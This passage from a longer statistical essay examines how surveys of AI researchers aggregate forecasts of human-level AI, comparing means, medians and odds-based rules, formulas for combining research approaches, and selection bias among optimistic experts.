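The mean, 15%, is the overall chance of HLMI by the date if somebody picks a panel member at random and adopts that person's forecast. It therefore suits a reader who thinks that one of the panel members is right but has no idea which. Such a reader gives a 10% chance that the right member is one of the ten, and the dilution claim is that 10% is too low.

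Opinions on real panels are usually more spread out than two blocks that each agree exactly, so a minority does affect the median, but only through which side of it the minority's members are on. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its LEAP panel, whose 339 experts at launch included 20 people from five leading AI companies. If all 20 gave dates earlier than the median, leaving them out would move the median from the 170th earliest forecast to the 180th. The median of the full panel would be the same whether those 20 had said 2027 or 2040, as long as both dates were earlier than the median.

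### Why averaging the years fails

The team could also average dates instead of probabilities, by taking the mean of the dates when each person's probability reaches 50%. But these dates can't be earlier than today and have no upper limit, so a few very late ones can largely determine the mean.

Adamczewski reports that among the people who filled in years for HLMI, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. The team recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, so with 875 people filling in years, four such answers would be enough to produce that mean. If the team had recorded "never" as a billion years, the mean would have been about ten times as long.

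Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. Someone who says "never" adds roughly 0% to the total for 2047, whatever huge number stands for "never" in the data, and can lower the mean by at most one person's share. Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the number they chose.

The median of the dates also works, and it gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski noticed this but had no proof. The curves match because a respondent gives at least a 50% chance by 2050 exactly when her date for a 50% chance is 2050 or earlier. So half of the panel gives at least 50% by 2050 exactly when half of the panel's dates are 2050 or earlier.

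### What the rules do to the 2023 answers

The raw answers from people who filled in probabilities need no fitted curves, so they show the difference between mean and median directly:

| Event | Mean | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% | 95% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% | 10% |
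| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% | 30% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% | 60% |

The first row closely resembles the hypothetical panel. At least half of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within ten years, while at least 15% gave it 50% or more. The early group raises the mean to 18.3%, but the median stays at 10%. For FAOL within 50 years, the mean is about two and a half times the median.

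Further into the future, the median overtakes the mean. Adamczewski compared the two rules for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations, and found this reversal in all six cases. In his charts of the FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060, a large majority gives very low probabilities and a small group gives high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near 100%. Most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived by 2500, and the remaining doubters pull the mean below the median. The HLMI answers follow the same pattern but are less lopsided.

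The median therefore removes those who expect machines to reach the forecast capability soon from the near-term forecast, and those who doubt they ever will from the far-term forecast. If ninety panel members gave a 90% chance by 2100 and ten gave 30%, the mean would be 84% and the median 90%. Removing both minorities makes the median curve steeper than the mean curve, so a reader who sees only the median curve will think the respondents are surer of the date than they are.

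The two rules roughly agree near the 50% point. Averaging the curves gives waits of 17 and 34 years for the two forms of the HLMI question, while taking the median answers gives 20 and 40. Respondents with early forecasts may have made the headline forecast about three to six years earlier than the middle respondent's. But many people answer in round numbers, so these medians are not precise.

### Where 2073 comes from

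Adamczewski's preferred curve gives a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the published date for HLMI. The date is probably later because he merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, weighting the two questions equally, and not because he also replaced the mean with the median. The merging alone would probably have moved the 50% date even later than 2073.

He does not list dates for the merged answers under the mean, but the published curves allow a rough estimate. With equal weights, the merged curve is halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves in every year. For example, his figures for the published method put the chance by 2110 at 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so the merged chance is 65%.

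| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean (published method) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean (published method) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, mean (rough estimate) | about 2037 | about 2080 | well after 2110 |
| Both merged, median (Adamczewski's choice) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The estimates assume straight lines between the known points and could be off by several years. Adamczewski puts the FAOL date at 2110, while the journal paper has 2116. His preferred curve also uses his own fitted distributions, which make little difference.

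Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers moves the 50% date about 33 years later, and taking the median then moves it back by about seven. Using the median matters more for the 20% and 80% dates. It accounts for roughly 11 of the 17 years by which the 20% date moves, and it pulls the 80% date back from well after 2110 to 2103, which hides the long tail that the FAOL answers would otherwise add. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate, his method gives 50% dates very close to the published ones.

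He argues for merging because the two questions ask about the same event and readers will remember only one number. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date. He also points out that the team already merges the two forms of each question, even though the answers to those also differ widely.

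That last argument is fair, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't make either right. If the FAOL answers are late because respondents had just been thinking about surgeons and truck drivers, merging carries that effect into the headline forecast. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. Keeping the questions separate is safer for assessing the dilution claim, because merging moves the 50% date by more than any plausible correction to the mix of respondents would.

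### What happens to confident answers

The geometric mean of odds helps a small group most when its members are very confident. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. A forecast of 0.1% is a much stronger claim than one of 1%, but the mean barely reflects the difference.

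In the hypothetical panel, the same property gives the ten more influence. If they raise their probability from 90% to 99.9%, the mean rises by one percentage point and the geometric mean of odds by seven. But a confident majority affects the geometric mean just as strongly. If the ten stay at 60% and the other ninety drop from 10% to 1%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 12.6% to 1.6%, well below the mean of 6.9%.

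For dates in the near future, the second case is closer to the ESPAI, because many of its most extreme answers come from people who are sure that nothing will happen soon. At least 15% of those who filled in probabilities gave HLMI a 0% chance within ten years. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one makes the whole product zero, whatever everyone else answered. A single 100% has the opposite effect, and if the panel contains both, the result is undefined. Adamczewski could not use the rule on the survey for this reason, since in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are too close to 0 or 1 for a computer to tell the difference.

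One remedy is to cap the extremes, which statisticians call winsorizing. An analyst might raise every probability below 1% to 1% and lower every probability above 99% to 99% before applying the formula. The result depends heavily on where the caps are, so Adamczewski does not recommend this method for a headline forecast. He used it to find out how much confidence the ordinary mean leaves out. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean roughly equaled a geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%.

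On these data, taking the mean is roughly like treating anyone who claims to be more than 90% sure as only 90% sure. Adamczewski considers this quite extreme, and finds it odd in a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. His second point is weaker than it looks, because caps at 10% and 90% leave those answers unchanged and affect only stronger claims.

The ordinary mean can hurt or help a confident minority. A researcher who gives 99.9% because of what she has seen in her own laboratory has barely more influence than a colleague who gives 90%. If her confidence is justified, the average loses valuable information, in addition to what it loses by weighting all respondents equally. But sceptics who give 0.1% also have barely more influence than those who give 10%. Compared with an uncapped geometric mean of odds, the ordinary mean therefore gives more influence to a small group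 that expects HLMI soon when the majority is nearly certain it won't come.

### Choosing a rule and showing the spread

The best rule depends on why some answers are extreme. If they come from well-calibrated people with evidence the others lack, the geometric mean of odds makes the most use of them. If many come from carelessness or a misread question, the median is safer. The ESPAI probably has some of each. Hundreds of answers gave a lower probability for a later deadline than for an earlier one, and few respondents had thought a great deal about the date, so there is some reason not to take forecasts of 0% or 100% at face value.

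Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option. He chose the median only because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities, and he has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. The mean has a practical advantage for judging the dilution claim, because it changes in proportion to any error in a group's share of the panel, while the median may not move at all or may jump.

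He is much more confident about another recommendation, to show how widely the answers vary. The published charts include a 95% confidence interval around the average, but this only measures how precisely the survey estimated that average. The interval narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, and Grace and colleagues warn readers not to take this as a sign that opinions converged. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the entire chart.

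Adamczewski therefore shades the middle half of the curves. For his merged question, this range runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He also advises against quoting a single year, and prefers to say that the respondents think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

A chart like this would keep an early minority visible whatever rule is used to combine the answers. A quarter of the answers give more than a 60% chance by 2048, although the median for that year is only 20%. The researchers in that quarter don't necessarily share an outlook, because the form of the question also affects who ends up in it. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and people who filled in years for HLMI gave earlier dates than people who filled in probabilities for FAOL. Finding out whether researchers in general approaches are unusually common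 in the early quarter would require comparing people who answered the same question in the same form.

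## When each researcher reports on one route to human-level AI

Taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds assumes that all respondents are forecasting the same event. If they mostly report on how their own area of AI is going, they are forecasting different events. The date of HLMI then depends on whether success in one area is enough or many areas must succeed first.

### The earliest, the median and the latest approach

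Suppose that researchers pursue n approaches. Tₖ is the date when approach k reaches human level, and Fₖ(t) is the probability that it does so by date t. If any one approach is enough, HLMI arrives on the earliest of these dates, T. It fails to arrive by t only if every approach has failed to get there. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the probability of that is the product of their separate chances of failure, so

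P(T ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(t))

If HLMI needs every approach, it arrives on the latest date, and

P(T ≤ t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₙ(t)

Human-level AI could also need more than one approach but not all of them. If it needs half, it arrives roughly when the median approach succeeds. This case has no equally short formula, so an analyst has to add up the probabilities of every combination in which at least half of the approaches succeed.

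If one approach has a 60% chance of reaching human level by a certain date and nine others have a 5% chance each, the mean probability is 10.5% and the median is 5%. But if the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.95⁹, or about 75%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.6 × 0.05⁹, or about one in 850 billion.

Independence is a strong assumption, because different approaches often use the same chips and depend on the same investors. At the opposite extreme, whenever a harder approach succeeds, all the easier ones do too. The nine long shots then succeed only if the leading approach does, so they add nothing to its 60%.

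| Approaches needed | Chance if independent | Chance if fully nested |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 75% | 60% |
| Five of the ten | 0.04% | 5% |
| All ten | practically 0% | 5% |

The mean of 10.5% matches none of these. If one approach is enough, the chance is at least 60%, and it could be above 75% if the approaches tend to succeed in different circumstances.

The independent formula is also sensitive to how finely an analyst divides the field. With fifty long shots at 5% instead of nine, it gives 97%, while the nested figure is still 60%. The analyst could get many of the extra approaches by splitting robotics into grasping, walking and so on, which would change nothing about the technology.

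In the hypothetical panel of 100, suppose that the ten who give 60% are all reporting on one approach, and the ninety who give 10% are reporting on nine others, with ten people on each. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁹, or about 85%. Even if the other nine can succeed only when the first does, the chance is 60%. On this reading, the equally weighted average of 15% would be much too low, and so would the 35% that results from giving the ten half of the total weight.

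### Asking how far an area has come

Some surveys do ask researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area has covered. If it has covered a share f in y years and continues at the same speed, the time left is

y/f − y

If a researcher in 2016 had seen her area cover a fifth of the distance to human level in ten years, the rest would take 10/0.2 − 10 = 40 years at the same rate, so her area would reach human level in 2056.

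The assumption of constant speed matters a lot when an area has covered only a small share of the distance. An area that has covered 5% in twenty years needs another 380 years at the same speed, but only about 22 if the share covered doubles every five years.

The economist Robin Hanson started using this method in 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the areas he knew best, those related to probability, had come 5–10% of the way in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He put the same question to people he met at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, and then to other researchers until 2017, about 15 in all. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers person by person. The last column here applies the formula to some of them:

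| Area | Year of answer | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | already past human level | by about 1993 |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Computer-assisted training | 2013 | 1% | 3993 |
| Human-understandable explanation | 2017 | under 0.5% | about 6000 or later |

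Even two researchers in the same area could give very different answers. A second researcher, asked in 2016 about language, gave 10%, which implies reaching human level in 2196, about a century later than the first answer implies.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) gives a median for the whole survey of 372 years from 2020, or 2392, which is the date implied by the answer about analogical reasoning. Four of the nine people who answered a question about acceleration said progress was speeding up, so assuming a constant speed may be wrong for many of these areas.

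The first row is a problem for applying the earliest-date formula to areas like these. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as when a school draws up a timetable. Programs were better at it than people by the early 1990s, but human-level AI did not follow. The formula works only for approaches whose success would amount to HLMI, and the general approaches are the only ones for which that is true by definition.

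### The same question in the ESPAI

AI Impacts first asked machine learning researchers its version of the question in the 2016 ESPAI, and the researchers named 42 areas. AI Impacts excluded answers of 100% or more, because it was interested in areas that had not yet reached human level, and used 107 of 111 responses. It counted the remaining years from 2020, when it published the analysis.

| Respondents | Median years left from 2020 | Median year |
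|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 2056 |
| Named machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Named a narrow subfield | 44 | 2064 |
| Under 10 years in their area | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years in their area | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years in their area | 142 | 2162 |

The second and third rows are closer than most survey results to the comparison that the dilution claim requires. People who named "machine learning" or "deep learning" as their area expected it to reach human level 12 years sooner than people who named an area such as robotics expected theirs to. AI Impacts had expected the opposite, since machine learning as a whole should presumably reach human level only after its parts have. Perhaps those who gave the broad answer were thinking of a general method that would soon work for many tasks, or were judging the field by its most impressive results.

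The 12-year figure is not very reliable because AI Impacts gives the sizes of the two groups as 69 and 70. These add up to 139, but it used only 107 responses, so at least one of the sizes must be wrong. The groups by experience do add up to 107, with 69 people under ten years and 38 at ten or more, so the 69 may have been taken from there by mistake.

The other reason is that experience makes a much bigger difference than breadth. Deep learning had become popular only a few years before the survey, so many of the people who named it had probably not worked in it for long. If the broad group contained more newcomers, that could explain the whole gap. Separating the two effects would require comparing broad and narrow answers from equally experienced people.

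The 142-year figure comes from only eight people, and it may reflect the question more than it reflects AI. A researcher with exactly twenty years in an area gets 142 years by answering that the area has covered about 12% of the distance. One with five years gets the newcomers' median of 24 by answering about 15%. Their answers are nearly the same but cover very different periods. Most of the progress may have happened in the last few years, as AI Impacts suggests. But respondents may also choose a modest percentage without thinking much about the period it covers, and the formula then gives later dates for longer careers.

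The 19-year median projection from the 2023 round may be too long. Grace and colleagues describe the calculation as time divided by the fraction covered, and do not mention subtracting the years already worked. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so if the team did not subtract those years, the time left in 2023 was closer to 14 years. Even with the full 19 years, the projected date moved from 2056 in the first round to 2042. If every area had progressed at a constant speed and the respondents had been similar, the date should have stayed about the same.

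### Why the two kinds of answer disagreed

When Hanson's survey was the only one of its kind, its answers looked very odd next to the dates researchers gave when asked directly. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, although most subfields had apparently covered only 5–10% of the distance to it in the past twenty years.

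One of the explanations she listed is close to the dilution claim. AI researchers might expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce AI with the full range of human skills, without contributions from many others. In that case, slow progress in the typical subfield would be weak evidence about when such AI will arrive. She also thought that Hanson's small sample might have happened to cover slow subfields or people who are hard to impress, and that asking in conversation might have encouraged people to agree with him. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take when asked directly. Both questions might also be too hard for anyone to answer meaningfully.

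The 2016 survey, which had a larger sample of machine learning researchers, makes the sampling explanation more plausible. The median projection from progress in respondents' own areas was 2056, the same year the median respondent gave for a 50% chance of HLMI. Because the two dates matched, there was less need to suppose that respondents were counting on a few fast subfields. But the mismatch remained among the most experienced researchers, who most resemble the people Hanson asked, and AI Impacts notes that other ways of asking for the HLMI date gave less consistent results. Hanson had also included areas outside machine learning, such as analogical reasoning, which nobody in the 2016 sample named.

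### From many areas to one date

AI Impacts turns the projections for separate subfields into a date for human-level AI by assuming that it arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This assumption is convenient, but there is no strong reason for it. AI Impacts itself points out that a few subfields might reach human level much earlier than the rest and produce something that people would call AGI, which would make the date earlier than the median. The date could also be later, because some subfields that matter for AGI may not exist yet, and nobody can report on those.

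Grace and colleagues are more sceptical about inferring any date from such projections. They write that no clear proportion of areas must reach human level before machines can do every task. If the areas are methods, a few extremely successful ones could automate every task while most others remain far from human level. If the areas are outcomes, those that respondents name probably do not cover every human task.

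Methods and outcomes therefore need different formulas. Several methods may be able to do the same task, so only the quickest counts for that task. But HLMI requires every task, so the slowest task counts. If T(j, k) is the date when method k can do task j, and different machines may do different tasks, then

T = maxⱼ minₖ T(j, k)

In words, find the earliest date for each task, and then take the latest of those dates. With two methods, two tasks and invented dates, the calculation looks like this:

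| Method | Desk work | Wiring a house |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2032 | 2060 |
| Robot learning | 2070 | 2045 |
| Earliest | 2032 | 2045 |

HLMI arrives in 2045. If a single method had to do everything, it would arrive in 2060, when language models could wire a house. The earliest date in the table, 2032, is not the HLMI date in either case.

In this example, the language model researchers could be right about desk work without knowing when HLMI will come. If they forecast 2028 instead of 2032, the date for HLMI would still be the roboticists' 2045. The language model researchers' knowledge would matter for HLMI if their method also turned out to be the quickest way to do the slow tasks. If language models could wire a house by 2038, for example, HLMI would arrive in 2038. Much of the dilution claim therefore depends on how general the approach is, and particularly on whether it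 extends to physical work.

### Why the formula does not fit direct answers

The ESPAI's headline dates come from the HLMI question, not from the questions about progress in an area. A respondent who answers the HLMI question as asked has already allowed for all the routes, including those she does not work on. Her answer is an estimate of P(T ≤ t). Using it in the formula as one of the Fₖ counts the same routes again for every respondent. Treating each person on the panel of 100 as a separate, independent route would give a chance of HLMI above 99.99999%, though nobody on the panel thinks it is more than 60%.

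If the ninety answered the question as asked, they also disagree with the ten about the general approach. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance by any route can't consistently give more than 10% to one route that would be enough on its own. The ninety may be badly informed about that route, but their low estimates still reflect opinions about it, and the question is again how much weight those opinions deserve.

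So the earliest-date formula supports the dilution claim only to the extent that respondents misread the question. A survey could check this by asking each person for two probabilities, one that her own approach will lead to HLMI by a given date and one that any approach will. If most people gave the same number twice, they would probably be judging the whole field by their own part of it. If the second number was usually much higher, they would be allowing for other routes.

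### How many approaches researchers have in mind

In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute to HLMI before they asked about dates, partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve. The percentages of respondents who chose each approach add up to more than 450%, even without the option that no method will ever contribute, so the average respondent chose between four and five approaches. Respondents evidently had more than their own specialty in mind when they reached the question about dates.

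They also seem to have expected a combination of approaches. Integrated cognitive architectures, which join many mental abilities in one system, and algorithms taken from the study of the brain each got 42%. Logic-based systems got 21% and robotics only 4%. An approach can contribute to HLMI without being enough to produce it, so these answers give little support to a formula in which HLMI arrives as soon as one approach succeeds.

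About a third of respondents (32.5%) ticked "other method(s) currently completely unknown". If they are right that such a method will matter, no survey can give more weight to its researchers, because nobody is working on it yet. Forecasters can only assign some probability to such a method, and people who work on today's leading approach are not obviously better than others at estimating that probability.

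Some of the ticks seem unreliable. Almost 18% chose the option that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% answered "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance of it. Some people may have ticked the option to protest against the list, or because they read the list carelessly.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

A more recent survey includes a direct question about today's main general approach. In March 2025 AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought out a report on where research in the field is heading. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the report covers 17 topics and was led by Francesca Rossi, AAAI's outgoing president. Rossi was also one of Hanson's respondents, and told him in 2015 that constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way in twenty years and was slowing down.

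The report also includes a survey of AI researchers. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. More than 60% saw a role for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and facts, in any system that approaches human-like reasoning. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies.

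The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, however, because people could choose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) says that 31% of respondents answered the questions on AI systems with physical bodies, and warns readers in that chapter to keep this self-selection in mind. The share was 36% for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 170 people, who were probably more interested in AGI than the other respondents.

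The result appears to count against the dilution claim, because most of these researchers reject the idea that the leading general approach will be enough, and they presumably know something about it. But few of them can have worked on the largest models, since only 19% were in companies. Supporters of the claim can also reply that they would expect outsiders to be a large majority. The answers date from before March 2025, so they don't reflect what the models have done since.

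A researcher can also be sceptical about scaling and still expect HLMI early. Suppose she gives scaling alone a 25% chance of producing HLMI by 2042, and gives everything else an independent one-in-three chance of doing so. Her overall chance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.667, or 50%. She would call scaling "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and give 2042 as her date in the ESPAI. The earliest-date formula is appropriate here because she is combining her own probabilities for different routes.

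"Something else" may also include today's models as a component. The AAAI chapter on physical systems mentions good work on adapting large language models to produce plans for robots. A robot that uses a language model to plan and another method to move its hands combines two approaches, and its success would make researchers in both partly right.

### LeCun and the advocates of scaling

The best-known critic of scaling in 2026 is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. These systems are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, predict the results of their actions, and choose actions accordingly. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the companies he criticises, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta,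 talk about reaching superintelligence by scaling language models.

LeCun has stated his objection more strongly at some times than at others. He told *Wired*, as quoted by The News International, that language models would become more useful, especially for writing code, but said "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". At a conference in June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". In the formula, a dead end has a probability of zero at every date, while a slow path has a low probability that rises with time. The slow-path claim is much easier to defend, since nobody can yet show that the probability is zero.

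His argument is mostly about physical tasks. In October he told an audience in Seoul that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is far less predictable. In the invented table of methods and tasks, he would not object much to an early date for desk work, but he would give language models a very late date for house wiring or leave that entry blank.

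LeCun also said that language had turned out to be easy for machines. The people who told Hanson about language in 2013 and 2016 had reported progress that implied human level would be reached in 2093 or 2196. If LeCun is even roughly right, those projections were far too late, and he has no reason to exaggerate what language models can do. His claim about the physical world could prove wrong in the same way, since it also relies on what machines have been unable to do so far.

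LeCun complicates the dilution claim because he also belongs to a small group with a general approach. He hopes that world models will lead to systems that can plan and reason, and perhaps to human-level intelligence. A rule that gives extra weight to people working on general approaches would have to include both him and the researchers who scale language models, and he disagrees with them about whether language models lead to HLMI. It is also unclear which way his forecast would move the average, because he told the June audience that his company's goal would not be reached next year but gave no date.

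He also has the kind of financial interest that people hold against the heads of the other companies. Observer reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, on the premise that the rest of the industry is starting from the wrong place. If we gave the other heads' views less weight because they have money at stake, we would have to do the same with his.

Language models and world models are not independent routes either. AMI's investors include Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry uses, and members of AMI's team have worked at Meta and Google DeepMind. A chip shortage or a fall in investment would slow both approaches. If each had a 40% chance of leading to HLMI by a certain date, the chance that at least one did would be 64% if they were independent, but 40% if they always succeeded or failed together.

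## Optimism from self-selection, or better information

Researchers who scale language models or build world models chose those approaches, presumably because they expected them to work. If either approach could produce HLMI alone, they would be the obvious people to ask about it, but their early dates may come either from what they have learned since or from their initial optimism.

### How a field attracts early forecasts

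According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the more optimistic people in AI are more likely to choose AGI research. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on largely unrelated things, such as general optimism and beliefs about the history of technology. AI researchers, and AGI researchers even more so, should therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they knew what the researchers know.

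Self-selection can make a field's forecasts optimistic without anyone reasoning badly. Even if each person's guess is as likely to be too late as too early, the field attracts more of the people whose guesses are early. The argument is weaker for forecasts made with an explicit procedure others can check, but AI Impacts thinks most predictions about AI depend heavily on personal judgement.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that everyone in a large group has the same evidence, which points to the right date, but each person's forecast has an error unrelated to that evidence. These errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 years. The most optimistic tenth of the group join the field.

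1. In a normal distribution, the top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Every joiner is therefore at least 1.28 × 20 ≈ 26 years early.
2. The average of the top tenth, in standard deviations, is the height of the bell curve at that cutoff divided by the share of people above it, or 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755. Joiners are on average 1.755 × 20 ≈ 35 years early.
3. The errors of the whole group average zero, so the other nine-tenths must be late by enough to cancel this out. They are on average 0.1 × 35 / 0.9 ≈ 4 years late.

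A survey that weighted everyone equally would get the right date. If it gave the joiners half the total weight, its average would be nearly 16 years early. So if the early dates come only from selection, giving insiders more weight adds an error that equal weighting avoids. But the errors cancel only if the survey includes the people who did not join. The ESPAI surveys only AI researchers, so its average would still include any optimism that draws people to AI as a whole.

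The example exaggerates these errors, because people also choose a field because of the salary, a good supervisor or a talent for mathematics. If the correlation between optimism and the inclination to join is 0.46, both errors shrink to 46% of their size. Joiners' forecasts are then about 16 years too early and everyone else's about two years too late, a gap of 18 years.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derives a similar effect from how people choose between options. Someone who picks the action that looks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. Suppose two approaches would reach human level in the same year, and each researcher's estimate for each approach has an independent random error with a standard deviation of ten years. Everyone joins the approach that looks quicker to them. On average,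 researchers then expect their own approach to reach human level 5.6 years too early and the other one 5.6 years too late. The two camps' average estimates for each approach therefore differ by 11 years, although their information is equally good.

Specialists make the same mistake, but it has less effect on their HLMI dates. A speech researcher who is too hopeful about speech recognition can still think HLMI is far away. Someone who is too hopeful about a general approach will usually give an early date for HLMI, because she expects the approach to produce it.

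Van den Steen finds that the same mechanism makes people overestimate how precise their estimates are, and makes them credit successes to their own choice but blame failures on outside factors. Researchers affected this way would learn slowly from setbacks, and their confidence would be poor evidence that they know the date.

### How large the bias could be

AI Impacts tries to estimate the maximum size of the selection bias by comparing AGI researchers' forecasts with those of other AI researchers. Selection, wishful thinking and several other causes could make the AGI researchers' forecasts earlier, and AI Impacts sees few reasons to expect the opposite. The selection bias is therefore probably no larger than the whole gap between the two groups. AI Impacts attributes most of the bias to the AGI researchers because they are the much smaller group.

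In the MIRI collection of published predictions, the gap between the medians is 18 years. Suppose that selection explains all of it and that a tenth of AI researchers work on AGI. For the errors to cancel across the field, AGI researchers must be 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 years early and the others 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years late. But AGI researchers made 13 of the 29 predictions by AI researchers since 2000, so the average error of the pooled predictions is

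(13 × 16.2 − 16 × 1.8) / 29 ≈ 6.3 years early

This figure is rough because it treats medians as means. It would change little if one AI researcher in fifty worked on AGI, rather than the assumed one in ten. The pooled predictions would then be nearly eight years early.

AI Impacts estimates the bias in collected predictions at "roughly decades", because it also allows for optimists being more likely to enter AI at all. People outside AI gave a median date 50 years later than AI researchers outside AGI. But the collection has only six recent statements from people outside AI, and they may also give later dates because they know less about the field.

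The limit could be too low because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, expertise might move forecasts in either direction. If optimism moved AGI researchers' forecasts 30 years earlier and their knowledge of unsolved problems moved them 12 years later, the gap would be 18 years, but the selection bias would be 30. The gap also excludes any optimism that the two groups share.

But who joins a field may not explain all of the 18 years. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that early predictions are more likely to reach the public. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. The way people compile predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. An early version of the MIRI collection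 counted the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but recorded nothing for Kapor.

AI Impacts compared published statements with surveys and estimates very roughly that these effects make the median statement less than a decade too early. The effects would widen the gap between the groups only if they were stronger among AGI researchers, which nobody seems to have checked.

### Comparing insiders and outsiders in surveys

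For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee put the same questions to AGI researchers and others in the summer of 2018. They approached random conference attendees and received 119 complete answers at ICML and IJCAI, and 45 at a conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, and avoided terms such as AGI.

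After controlling for job, region and gender, people at the human-level AI conference expected to wait less than half as long as the others for a single system that could do 99% of tasks. For a set of narrow systems that could together do half of all tasks, they expected a wait only about 31% shorter, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. (These figures assume that the paper uses natural logarithms.) The groups seem to disagree more about general systems than about narrow ones. That is consistent with self-selection, since people presumably join AGI research because they think general AI is near, but it is also consistent with AGI researchers knowing more about general AI.

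Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that attendees of the human-level AI conference were also less uncertain, because they left fewer years between their 10% and 90% dates. But for the single system that could do 99% of tasks, their range was 53% narrower than everyone else's and their wait was 54% shorter, so their uncertainty was about the same in proportion to the wait.

These results suggest that optimism shortens the expected wait by a proportion, not by a fixed number of years. In 2016, the average respondent expected to wait 45 years for HLMI, so someone who expected half that wait predicted it about 22 years earlier than average. In the latest ESPAI round, the average wait was 18 years, so the same proportion makes a difference of nine years. A shift of 35 years, as in the invented example, would put HLMI in the past. Estimates of the bias in years based on old predictions are therefore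 probably too large for current ones.

It is less clear that people who go into AI are more optimistic than people who don't. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that AGI researchers were predisposed to early dates, so he surveyed authors and senior researchers from AI and robotics more broadly. For comparison, he also surveyed readers of The Conversation, a news website that works with universities. All respondents used the less demanding definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's survey.

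| Group | Respondents | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
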